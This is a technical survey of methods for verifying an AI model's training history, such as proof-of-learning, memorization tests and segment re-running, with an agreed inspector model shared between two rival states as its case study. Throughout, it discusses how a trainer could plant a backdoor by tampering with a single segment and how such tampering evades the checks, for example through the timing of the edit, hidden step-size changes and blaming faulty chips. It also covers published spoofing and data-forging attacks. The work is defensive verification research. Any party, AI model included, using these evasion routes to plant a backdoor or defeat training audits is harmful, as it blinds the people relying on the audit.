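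The Open-1B team had to work around random number generators that vary between platforms. These can cause much larger differences, because they change the starting weights completely.

| Source of variation | Repeating the run on the same machines | Moving to other chips or another number of them |
|---|---|---|
| Thread order in attention gradients | Can differ | Can differ |
| Automatic choice of kernel | Can differ if it depends on timing | Can differ |
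| Order of combining gradients | Can differ if the network changes | Can differ |
| Number of GPUs or micro-batches | Same | Can differ |
| Fused operations and rounding rules | Same | Can differ between chip types |
| Subnormal numbers | Same | Can differ between chip types |
| Random number generator | Same | Can differ between platforms |

Software bugs also cause variation. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs in which a timing error in one kernel altered a few rows of a table when rare patterns of text appeared. Experts spent five days on it without finding the cause. The loss was identical to that of a correct run at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. If A found a few altered rows like these in a checkpoint from B, it could easily mistake them for tampering.

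### How far honest runs drift apart

A rounding difference carries forward from step to step and can grow. Researchers have measured this in small models. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) found that when image classifiers were trained repeatedly with fixed seeds, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.027 when the seeds varied. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that weights diverged within 100 steps on GPUs with everything else held constant, while models trained on ordinary processors (CPUs) were still identical after 10,000 steps. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 training runs of a small network on citation data produced 1,000 different sets of weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware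 Nondeterminism* (2024) showed that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

Newer experiments on language models show more clearly which changes matter. Rhyner and colleagues ran a model of the inspector's size, Qwen3-8B, on two GPUs and then on four, with everything else the same. Repeating the two-GPU run reproduced it bit for bit. Moving to four GPUs changed some next-word predictions even before any training, and 18 times as many changed in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one. They also trained the model for 200 steps in the 4-bit format on AMD and Nvidia chips, from identical starting states and with each vendor's own matrix routines. The losses differed from the first step. The median gap was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest gaps were 13% and 20%, respectively.

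In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) followed the drift over a full pretraining run. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters twice, for 69,369 steps each time, with the same seed, data order, software and type of GPU. The weights differed after the first step. They then measured the distance between the finished models' weights, relative to the size of the weights. Two unrelated sets of the same size would be about 1.41 (√2) apart. Models from different seeds ended 1.42 apart, and the two runs with the same seed ended 1.32 apart. Both runs still had nearly the same loss on unseen text as the original models, within about 0.011 after the early steps.

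Chang and colleagues suspect that the attention gradients caused the variation, because they had not turned on the settings that make GPU operations deterministic. Their result therefore shows what happens when nobody controls the variation. A verifier with only the final weights of two such runs could hardly tell an honest rerun from a run with a different seed.

Small numerical differences can also change a model's behavior. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, and measured how often it admitted that an attempt had failed. They fixed the seed and the data order and changed only how the program divided each batch into micro-batches. Across six divisions, the share of failures it admitted ranged from 19% to 85%, while the share of puzzles it solved stayed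 between 33% and 46%. When they repeated a run with the same division, the results matched bit for bit in all five tries.

Reinforcement learning probably makes the effect larger, because the model's own answers become its training examples. The reward also depended only on solving the puzzle, so it didn't encourage the model to admit failure. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues trained models to use a polite phrase without specifying when, and how often they used it ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When the phrase was tied to an explicit cue, 19 of 20 runs used it perfectly at the end of training. If the same holds for the inspector, its verdicts on clearly labeled kinds of record should vary little between honest runs. Its verdicts on ambiguous records, which A and B would care about most, could vary much more.

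### Chips that silently compute wrong results

Sometimes a chip gets a calculation wrong without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

ByteDance has published several studies of the problem. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta's figure works out to about one per 3.5 million, but it includes only errors that interrupted the run. The risk to the inspector depends on how much computing its training takes. Chang and colleagues mention research runs for 7-billion-parameter models that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. At ByteDance's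 rate, such a run would have slightly under a 1% chance of an incident, and a run of a million GPU-hours would have about a 40% chance.

Defective chips are hard to find. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 of them and reported that standard stress tests miss more than 60%, because many faults appear only with particular operations and data. One GPU produced errors smaller than 0.001. The defective chips' memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Some chips gave a wrong result every time the engineers replayed the calculation, and others did so about once in 100 million replays. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in at least six runs, at different steps.

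Corruption can also affect the finished model. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. Most errors in individual calculations were small, but some changed the final weights or caused sudden jumps in the loss.

One faulty chip can make an honest trainer fail a check. A and B can find out which result is right by replaying the disputed step on several healthy chips, but they still won't know whether the wrong result came from a fault or from tampering. Testing the suspect chip may not help, since a chip that errs once in 100 million replays will look healthy in almost any test. A trainer who tampered could blame a chip like this.

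### Tolerance or exact repetition

A verifier who compares weights can accept small differences, up to a tolerance that covers the drift between honest runs. Over a whole run like that of Chang and colleagues, the tolerance would have to be so wide that a model from a different seed would almost pass. A tolerance is more practical over short segments that start from a shared checkpoint, because rounding differences have less time to grow. Even then, the right limit is hard to choose. Zhou and colleagues point out that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw output scores but a sign of a serious bug in the loss. Any tolerance also lets a cheat make small deliberate changes.

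The alternative is to remove the variation, so that honest runs match bit for bit. A single differing bit would then be evidence of a bug, a faulty chip or tampering.

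## Checking a training log by sampling: proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Short segments of training are easier to check against a tolerance than a whole run, and checking them takes less computing. If the trainer saves regular checkpoints, a verifier can pick a few of the segments between them, re-run each from its starting checkpoint, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Re-running 5% of the segments takes about 5% as much computing as the training did. The strength of this evidence depends on how the verifier picks the segments and how many a cheat has to falsify.

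### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a complete scheme. During training, the trainer logs the weights once every L steps, the list of examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings, such as the step size. Shavit adds that for optimizers like Adam the log must include the optimizer state. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it. The verifier then does the following:

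1. Check that the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. If training began from an existing model, check that model's own log.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighboring checkpoints.
3. In each epoch, pick the Q segments in which the weights moved furthest.
4. For each of these segments, check the hashes of the data, load the starting checkpoint and re-run the L steps. Call the result W′, and the checkpoint that the trainer logged W.
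5. Accept the log if d(W′, W) ≤ ε for every chosen segment, where d is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance.

The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest re-run and smaller than the distance between two models trained separately on the same data. Jia and colleagues measured both with two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. Each trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. For ResNet-20, re-running a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between separately trained models. Re-running all of the training from the same starting weights and with the same batches gave an error of 96%, so the result was almost as far from the original as a separately trained model. Software settings that force deterministic operations reduced this to 57%, but slowed training and lowered accuracy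 by more than a percentage point. For ResNet-50, the settings did not reduce the error.

These results leave a wide gap in which to set ε if the segments are short. As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest setting ε to the average size of a few training steps. The right value depends on the model, the data, the hardware, the settings and the length of the segments, so the verifier has to calibrate it first.

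The verifier picks the largest changes in order to catch spliced logs. A thief who has stolen a finished model could train a new model for a few steps from random weights, then join this short log to one that starts from the stolen weights. Every segment would be genuine except the one at the splice. Jia and colleagues built such logs and found that the jump at the splice was about as large as the distance between unrelated models, and far larger than any honest step. Re-running the largest step in each epoch would catch it, while re-running the same number of steps at random would find it only once in 390 tries.

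Checking the Q largest steps of each epoch also has a weakness. A thief who knows Q can use a huge step size to make Q genuine but very large steps in every epoch, and the verifier will waste its checks on them. Jia and colleagues, who point this out, suggest using a larger Q, adding some random checks, or testing the model's accuracy during training, since huge steps would probably damage it.

The amount the trainer stores and the verifier re-runs depends mostly on L. Developers often save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so a log at that interval needs no extra storage. But each segment is then a whole epoch, so a verifier who re-runs the segment with the largest update in every epoch repeats the entire training. With a checkpoint every 12 steps, the verifier re-runs 12 of every 390 steps, or about 3%, but the trainer stores about 32 times as many checkpoints. Saving the weights in 16 bits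 instead of 32 halves the storage and adds very little error.

Checking a small share of the run can still expose most of the data to the verifier. Every epoch uses all the images again in a different order, so a verifier who re-runs 3% of each of 200 epochs will see about 99.8% of them. If a language model is trained in a single pass over its data, the verifier would see about 3%.

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who owns a model, and to let a company check the work of outside machines that it pays to do part of its training. They assume that the verifier is honest and that a thief has the weights, the data and the settings but not the random choices made during training. They count an attack as a success only if it takes less computing than honest training. These assumptions don't fit A and B. The inspector's trainer knows every random choice because it ran the training,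 and a state that wanted a blind inspector would willingly pay for two training runs instead of one. By 2022, other researchers had found ways to defeat the original scheme even under its own assumptions.

### Checking data and settings together

In 2023, Shavit shifted the question from who owns a model to whether its training followed the rules. In Shavit's proposal, data-center chips save a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments. When a government finds such a hash, it asks the chip's owner for the run's training transcript. The owner must then show that this transcript really produced the weights, a task Shavit calls proof-of-training-transcript.

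A transcript counts as false if its data differ from the real data by more than an agreed number of additions and deletions, or if its settings differ by more than an agreed amount. A trainer can hide a lot by reporting correct data but false settings. For example, to stay under a limit on the size of training runs, it could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights computed from a short seed.

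Proof-of-training-transcript is harder than proof-of-learning because a cheating trainer starts with the true transcript and can use more compute than the original run did. Shavit left it as an open problem, but noted one advantage for the verifier. The trainer must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face, so verifiers can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

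The check would take place on a cluster of chips that both sides trust, cut off from any network. The trainer first hands over only hashes of the transcript, then brings the real files into the cluster, where the verification program checks them and outputs a pass or fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, and judges that re-running part of a training run in such a facility could verify practically all of its properties, including the model's design, settings and data.

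A and B agreed in advance how the model would be trained, so their problem is easier than that of Shavit's government, which discovers a model and has to work out its history. Re-running a segment with the agreed code, data and settings checks all three at once, because a deviation in any of them should give different weights. A and B still have to find the segments where the trainer deviated.

### Proof-of-training-data

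In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. They define a proof-of-training-data as a procedure that accepts an honest trainer's log with high probability, and rejects with high probability any log a cheat could feasibly construct with a different dataset. Their tests are heuristics, and they don't claim to meet this definition. They expect that any check that uses much less compute than a full re-run will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few documents.

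The main test relies on short-term memorization. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it slightly better than it predicts similar documents that it never trained on. This advantage shrinks as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it for a document d and a checkpoint W as follows:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on held-out documents is 3.0 at two neighboring checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 3.0 to 2.9. M then rises from 0 to 0.1, which suggests that the trainer used d in this segment. The difference for a single document is noisy, so the verifier samples many. Choi and colleagues sampled 1% of the documents in each segment in most of their experiments.

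To check the data order with these rises, the verifier samples documents from the claimed segment and counts how many have a rise above the median for all training documents. If the claimed order were false, each document would have an even chance of being above the median, and the chance of finding 80 or more above it in a sample of 100 would be less than one in a billion. The test shows which segment a document belongs to but not its place within the segment. When a hash of the dataset also fixes the data order, this check makes it very hard to find a second dataset that would explain the same checkpoints.

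To check for skipped data, the verifier counts the sampled documents whose rises fall below the 10th percentile for held-out documents. Documents that the trainer secretly skipped should behave like held-out ones, so 10% of them should fall below that threshold, while documents that the trainer used rarely do. If 2% of the sampled documents fall below it, the trainer can have skipped at most about 20% of the segment, because 10% of 20% is 2%.

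Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that they trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. On GPT-2, the test consistently distinguished complete segments from segments that had skipped as little as 5% of their data, across 20 random seeds. It gave a useful limit for the two larger Pythia models but not for the smallest. The memorization effect weakened late in training, when the step size is small, but was still clear at the end for the 1-billion-parameter model. The effect would probably be clear in an 8-billion-parameter inspector.

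With 1% samples, these tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training, because computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of a training step and the verifier needs four sets of losses. Re-running segments takes additional compute.

The memorization test can't detect added data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Choi and colleagues added extra data to one GPT-2 segment, either 50% more web text or 5% more text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The memorization test showed no difference. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and when the verifier re-ran it, the result was further from the logged checkpoint than honest repeats were from each other. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, re-running also detected an addition of about 3% (1/32).

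| What the trainer did | Memorization test | Size of weight changes | Re-running the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped 5% or more of a segment | Detects it | Not reliable | Detects it |
| Added a lot of data to one segment | Misses it | Usually shows a jump | Detects it |
| Added data to every segment | Misses it | No segment stands out | Detects it in any segment |
| Added a little data to one segment | Misses it | May show nothing | Detects it if the verifier picks that segment and the change exceeds the tolerance |

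The last case matters most for the inspector. A segment of the GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens. A few hundred documents of 1,000 tokens each, which might be enough to plant a backdoor, would be about a hundredth of that. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot detect backdoors inserted this way or small direct edits to the weights. They also warn that a trainer could hide a suspicious jump by briefly using a smaller step size than it reported.

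### How many segments to check

Since re-running is the only test that catches additions reliably, the verifier needs to know how many segments to re-run. Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false, and that the verifier picks segments at random. One pick lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − f. If the verifier makes k independent picks, all of them land on honest segments with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

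P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

To find the number of checks for a given P, solve for k:

k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If 1% of the segments are false, the verifier needs 459 checks for a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, since ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) = 458.2. If 10% are false, 44 checks are enough, and if only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs 4,603. The formula does not include the total number of segments, so 459 checks are 4.6% of the work in a run of 10,000 segments and less than 0.05% in a run of a million.

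The same arithmetic applies when a government samples chips instead of segments. Shavit calculated how many chips it would have to inspect for a 90% chance of finding a trace of a forbidden run the size of GPT-3's. A company with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need 243 inspections a year. A company with 100,000 would need about 24,300, because the run would occupy a share of its chips one hundredth as large.

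In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Their forger trained honestly for part of the run, then stopped and logged the last real checkpoint repeatedly. The verifier re-ran 10 segments of 50 steps each. When 10% of the run was fake, the formula's upper limit on the share of forgeries that pass was 35%, and 31% to 49% passed, depending on the network. When 30% was fake, the predicted share was 3%, and 2% to 4% passed. No forgery passed when half the run was fake.

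The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when the verifier re-runs it. One forgery in this experiment passed because the first 35 of its segment's 50 steps were real, which kept the error just within the tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues had set the tolerance from the verifier's own honest re-runs, and for one network it ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved in a segment.

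The trainer must also be unable to predict which segments the verifier will check. In SciCheck, the trainer commits to each epoch's checkpoints with a Merkle root, and the verifier then draws segments from that epoch using random numbers generated after the commitment. The trainer can then delete the checkpoints that the verifier did not draw, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But a trainer that knows there will be 10 draws can wait until all 10 have happened and then falsify the rest of the run with no risk of a check. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment with a fixed, independent probability instead, so that the trainer cannot use past draws to predict later ones.

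Finally, the log must show that each segment starts with exactly the weights that ended the one before, and that the last segment ends with the finished model. Otherwise, a trainer could log one run and deliver the model from another. A verifier can check these matches by comparing hashes, without re-running any training.

### When one false segment is enough

The formula is reassuring only if a cheating trainer has to falsify a fixed share of the run, but some kinds of cheating require falsifying only one segment. The trainer could follow the specification up to a certain checkpoint, train for the next segment on undeclared documents, log the resulting weights as the next checkpoint, and then follow the specification to the end. All the later segments would pass, because each was trained correctly from its starting checkpoint, even though the first of them started from tampered weights.

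If one of N segments is false, a verifier that re-runs k different segments chosen at random has a k/N chance of catching it. Re-running 459 of 10,000 segments gives a 4.6% chance, and a 99% chance would take 9,900. In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching a single tampered segment at 1.5% to 12%.

Shorter segments don't solve this. Suppose the inspector's training takes 100,000 steps and the verifier can re-run only 1,000 of them. Each checkpoint takes up 96 gigabytes.

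| Steps per segment | Checkpoint storage | Segments re-run | Chance of detection if 1% of all steps are false | Chance of detection if one segment is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 terabytes | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 960 terabytes | 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 | 9,600 terabytes | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% |

Short segments make it much easier to catch fraud spread over many steps, and they leave less room for tampering in any one segment. But a cheat who needs only one segment still has a 99% chance of escaping. It isn't clear how short a tampered segment could be and still leave a lasting backdoor in a model of the inspector's size. In data-ordering experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, ten batches were enough for a small image classifier.

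The verifier can do better than picking segments at random. The largest-change rule in proof-of-learning catches a cheat who swaps in completely different weights, because the swap produces a very large change. It is little help against a cheat who keeps the change in the tampered segment about as large as in its neighbors. Because later honest training might weaken a backdoor, a cheat would probably tamper near the end of the run, so the verifier should always re-run the last segments and spread its random picks over the rest. A cheat who expects this will tamper slightly earlier and accept that the backdoor may fade somewhat.

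A 1% chance of detection can still deter a covert adversary if the consequences of being caught are severe enough. But a backdoor in the inspector could hide every later violation by the party that planted it, so the gain from cheating would be unusually large.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent schemes keep the basic method but change who does the checking, how the log is structured, or how much the trainer must store. *SEDULity* (2025) uses proof-of-learning on a blockchain, where machines earn rewards for training models. Each member of a committee re-runs its own random selection of stages and compares hashes of the weights instead of measuring the distance between them. This works only if honest re-runs match bit for bit. If one member finds a false stage, the others re-run it to confirm.

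Choosing segments independently would also suit A and B, since neither would have to trust the other's choice or reveal its own in advance. If each re-ran a random 10% of the segments, together they would have a 19% chance of catching a single false one. But if the trainer secretly works for A, A will not report what it finds, and B should count only on its own 10% chance.

*OVIG* (2026) divides the run into equal intervals and has the trainer commit to a single ordered list of the states between them. The end of one interval is by definition the start of the next, so a trainer cannot stitch together segments from different runs. The interval length is adjustable, and longer intervals require less stored evidence but make the check coarser.

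SciCheck, published in November 2026, adds a statistical screen to the re-running of sampled segments. The verifier trains its own reference model and looks for unusual patterns in the gradients that the trainer reported. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, although re-running the sampled segments took less than 1.5 seconds. None of the statistical detectors could tell a forged run from an honest one much better than chance, because the forger had copied real gradient statistics. Nearly all the detection came from re-running segments. If A or B had enough compute for a full reference run, it would do better to repeat the inspector's training from the agreed seed.

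In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested the largest models so far, language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their system shortens the segment to a single step without storing a checkpoint for each one. After every step, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions to get a much smaller set of numbers, and records a hash of those numbers as a fingerprint. Each fingerprint must match the one at the start of the next step. The system also replays a random 1% of the steps while the weights are still in memory. With these checks, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

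The fingerprint doesn't cover every weight completely, so a cheater could look for weight changes that don't affect it. Liu and Sharma prove that such changes can't be confined to a few weights. They also tried to train a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently on chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint, and the fingerprint revealed every attempt they report. In tests with added, removed and swapped training data, their system detected nearly every attack large enough to matter by the standards of earlier poisoning research. In the same comparison, Choi and colleagues' memorization test could not reliably detect added data.

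However, they spread these attacks evenly over the run, which makes the attacks easiest to catch by sampling. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a cheat who puts one poisoned document in each of 250 steps has about a 92% chance of being caught, compared with 1% for a cheat who puts all 250 in a single step.

The replays also take place on the trainer's own machines. To make them trustworthy, Liu and Sharma provide a scrambled program that measures the rest of the system and signs the record, and they assume that the trainer can neither modify the program nor fake its behavior. They present this as an engineering compromise, with a cryptographic proof of the program's execution as the stricter but slower alternative. The compromise may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, the system's intended use, but it is much less reasonable when the trainer may be working for a government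 with highly skilled hackers.

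## Spoofing attacks on proof-of-learning and the defences

Sampling catches a false segment only if the segment fails when the verifier re-runs it. Jia and colleagues published the original scheme in 2021, and within a year other researchers had built spoofs, which are logs that pass verification despite containing almost no real training. In these attacks, the attacker has stolen a finished model and wants proof of having trained it. The attacker knows the final weights but not the steps that led to them, and has to invent steps that will pass, using less computation than honest training.

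### Doctored images

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, exploited two weaknesses: the tolerance, and the fact that the verifier does not know the training data in advance. They first tried to train a new model for a while, then alter one batch of images so that a single training step would jump to the stolen weights. This failed on CIFAR-10, where the forged log's error was about eight times that of an honest log, even though making it took as long as honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, argue that it failed because changing pixels can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the network has about 270,000 weights.

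In the version that worked, the thief invents a series of checkpoints leading from random starting weights to the stolen ones, each closer to the next than the tolerance. The thief then alters the images, too slightly for a person to notice, until training on them barely changes the model. When the verifier re-runs a segment, the weights stay almost where they started, within the tolerance of the next logged checkpoint, so the segment passes.

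Forging one step took 31 gradient computations, compared with one for an honest step, but the forged log needed far fewer steps than the 78,000 of honest training. A faster version doctored 100 batches together. With it, a forged log for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 passed the check if it had more than 1,000 steps, and took less time than honest training if it had fewer than about 6,000. The range that met both conditions was 1,500 to 4,000 steps for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and 500 to 18,000 for a smaller network on ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Forging still took less time when the thief used the weakest of four types of GPU and the honest trainer used the strongest.

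One defence is to shorten the segments, which allows a smaller tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that the attack failed on CIFAR-100 when they cut both the segment length and the tolerance to a tenth. Zhang and colleagues suggested tightening the tolerance as training proceeds, but noted that an attacker could respond by spacing the later checkpoints more closely. They also acknowledged that a verifier who knows the dataset beforehand can easily stop the attack by checking that the images are unchanged.

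### Tiny steps and decoys

Fang and colleagues found that the thief doesn't need to alter any images. Suppose the random starting weights and the stolen weights are 100 units apart and the tolerance is 1. The thief logs checkpoints half a unit apart on the straight line between them and declares a step size close to zero. Training with that step size leaves the weights almost unchanged, whatever the data, so each re-run ends about half a unit from the next checkpoint and passes.

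The attack worked on both networks from the original experiments, even against a verifier who re-ran every segment. It takes no training, and drawing the line takes less computation per checkpoint than one pass of the data through the model. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, that is at most a three-hundredth of the computation needed for honest training.

Their reply is a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update. Let u be the change in the weights that the trainer logged for a segment, and u′ the change that the verifier gets by re-running it. The segment passes only if

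|u − u′| < α × min(|u|, |u′|)

In the example, u is half a unit long and u′ is nearly zero, so their difference is about half a unit. That is much larger than u′, so the segment fails. With α = 1, this rule rejected both the tiny-step attack and the doctored images. In five runs, it did not reject honest training with a step size 100 times smaller than usual. Setting α = 1 also limits the angle between the logged and reproduced updates to at most 60 degrees. The rule was enough to stop every spoof known in 2022, but Fang and colleagues don't claim it is the best possible rule.

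Fang and colleagues' other attack uses the decoy trick that Jia and colleagues had foreseen. It targets the rule of re-running the Q largest updates in each epoch. With Q = 5, Fang and colleagues trained genuinely for five segments per epoch, using a very large step size, and invented the rest, so the verifier always picked the five genuine segments. Picking segments at random after the trainer has committed to the log defeats this version of the attack, because most of the log is false.

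*PoLO* (2025) avoids these attacks because the verifier does not re-run any training. The trainer divides training into stages and hides a watermark (a pattern that a later test can detect) in the weights at the end of each one. Each watermark depends on the previous stage. The verifier checks the watermarks and the model's accuracy, but gets no evidence about the training data, which is what A and B want to check.

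### Forged data records

A trainer can also keep the real checkpoints and lie about the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. If a person withdraws permission to use their data, privacy law may require a company that trained a model on it to make the model "unlearn" it, most reliably by retraining without it. A dishonest company could instead alter the log, replacing each batch that contains the person's record with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same gradient. The checkpoints stay the same, and each step still passes within the tolerance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a log cannot prove that a record was not used in training. The trainer can only show that it followed a particular procedure, which outsiders must be able to audit.

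Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) made this practical in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, which examines whether a company could deny having used a record even when a statistical test showed that it had. By reusing forged batches for many records, they made forging about a thousand times more efficient and produced passing logs for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for outliers, images unlike the rest of the data, and they proved that in linear models it must. This is mildly encouraging for the inspector, because documents with a strange trigger would probably be outliers too.

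Whether these logs would deceive a careful verifier depends on how much error the verifier tolerates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of forged batches with those of honest re-runs on four networks with up to 5.7 million parameters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, honest errors were at most about one millionth. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. Replacing one example was easier, but the error varied by several orders of magnitude depending on the example and the stage of training.

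Low precision helped the forger. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits than the usual one, errors from honest training grew by up to a thousandfold. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 gave errors about the same size as the honest ones, or ten times larger. Large models generally train in low precision, so a verifier who allows for its rounding errors also makes forgery easier.

Baluta and colleagues argued that a verifier should accept no error at all, since the original software and hardware repeat a calculation exactly. They proved that existing forging methods cannot reach zero error. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that re-runs on the same GPU with deterministic settings matched exactly. But when they trained on one type of GPU and re-ran on another, errors reached about one millionth even with those settings. They therefore consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the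 verifier can't use the original hardware.

Suliman and colleagues also asked whether a forger could match a gradient exactly. For fully connected networks, a simple kind in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, they proved that two different examples never give the same gradient. With larger batches, infinitely many substitutes can exist if pixels may take any value, including impossible ones. Nobody has an efficient way to find a substitute made of valid images, and they conjecture that none exists. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this by showing that, under mild assumptions, a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery, but its result does not cover examples that an attacker designs for the purpose.

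*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes two ways to deceive a verifier who re-runs the log. The first forges an existing log, which takes less computation but works only if the verifier's tolerance for mismatches is above zero. The second retrains the model in a way that preserves information from the data the company claims to have removed. This takes at least as much computation as honest retraining, which would deter most companies but not a state. Because a log that matches exactly must come from a real run, the second method has to exploit choices that the check leaves to the trainer, such as which examples go into each batch.

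### Why nobody has proved the check secure

Cryptographers usually want a proof that no feasible attack exists, rather than a list of attacks that failed. Fang and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that proving this for proof-of-learning would need a better theory of how neural networks learn.

The first open problem is how to set the tolerance. A smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest steps provably exists, but nobody knows how to calculate it, because rounding noise depends on the chips, the software and the stage of training. The second is how to choose which segments to check. To guarantee the whole run by checking part of it, the verifier would need a subset of updates in which at least one fails whenever any update in the run is false. Finding such a subset requires knowing which updates depend on which others, and optimization theory does not yet provide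 a way to work this out.

The third is the thief's knowledge of the final weights. Training can reach good weights by many routes, and nobody has proved that knowing the final weights doesn't reduce the computing needed to find a new, genuine route to them. Fang and colleagues looked for such routes and failed. Two ResNet-20 models trained independently on the same data ended 71 units apart, although their weight vectors were only 55 units long. Starting from a new model, no single training image gave an update that moved it closer to the stolen weights, either at the start or after 200 epochs. Inventing training data didn't work either, because changes that brought the model closer to the stolen weights usually made its training loss worse. A rigged optimizer steadily reduced the distance but was still far from the target after as much computing as honest training. Fang and colleagues describe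 these tests as incomplete, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still lists proof-of-learning among the unsolved problems of verification.

Most of this argument no longer applies if honest runs match bit for bit and the parties fix the specification in advance. The tolerance is then zero, so nobody has to calculate it. The specification allows only one sequence of checkpoints, because the seed, the data and the code determine every checkpoint. If a verifier re-runs every step and gets the same bits, the log must be the honest one. This proof assumes only that the hash function is sound and that the verifier's software and chips work correctly, so it does not depend on how neural networks learn.

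With exact matching, a verifier that re-runs only some segments can still miss false ones, but its chance of catching them depends only on how many segments it picks, however cleverly the cheat designed the false ones. Exact matching alone is not enough if the trainer can still choose the data and their order after seeing the final weights. Whether someone who stole the weights could forge a matching training record then remains an open question, and the failure of known forging methods is only evidence that it would be hard.

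### Making cheating unprofitable

Another approach accepts that some spoofs might pass and tries to make them a bad bet. In *OVIG*, the trainer pays a deposit before training and loses it if any sampled interval fails. *OVIG* gives a formula for how large the deposit has to be:

deposit > (S + (1 − p) × V) / (p − r) − R

Here S is the computing cost saved by cheating, V is the private value of cheating successfully, p is the chance of detection, r is the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest trainer, and R is the payment for the job. For a fine-tuning run of a million steps with intervals of 500 to 2,000 steps, a deposit of about $500 was enough if the verifiers checked 5% of the intervals. If they checked 1%, the deposit had to be about $2,400.

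These amounts suit a company that might cheat to save on computing, but a state would cheat to gain V. If V, the value to the state of a blind inspector, were $10 billion, and the chance of detection were 5% and the chance of a false rejection 0.5%, the deposit would have to exceed $210 billion. No state would hand over that much, so the penalty would have to be mostly political, such as the collapse of the agreement or retaliation by the other side. *OVIG* also assumes that most members of the checking committee are honest, but a committee of two rivals has no majority if they disagree.

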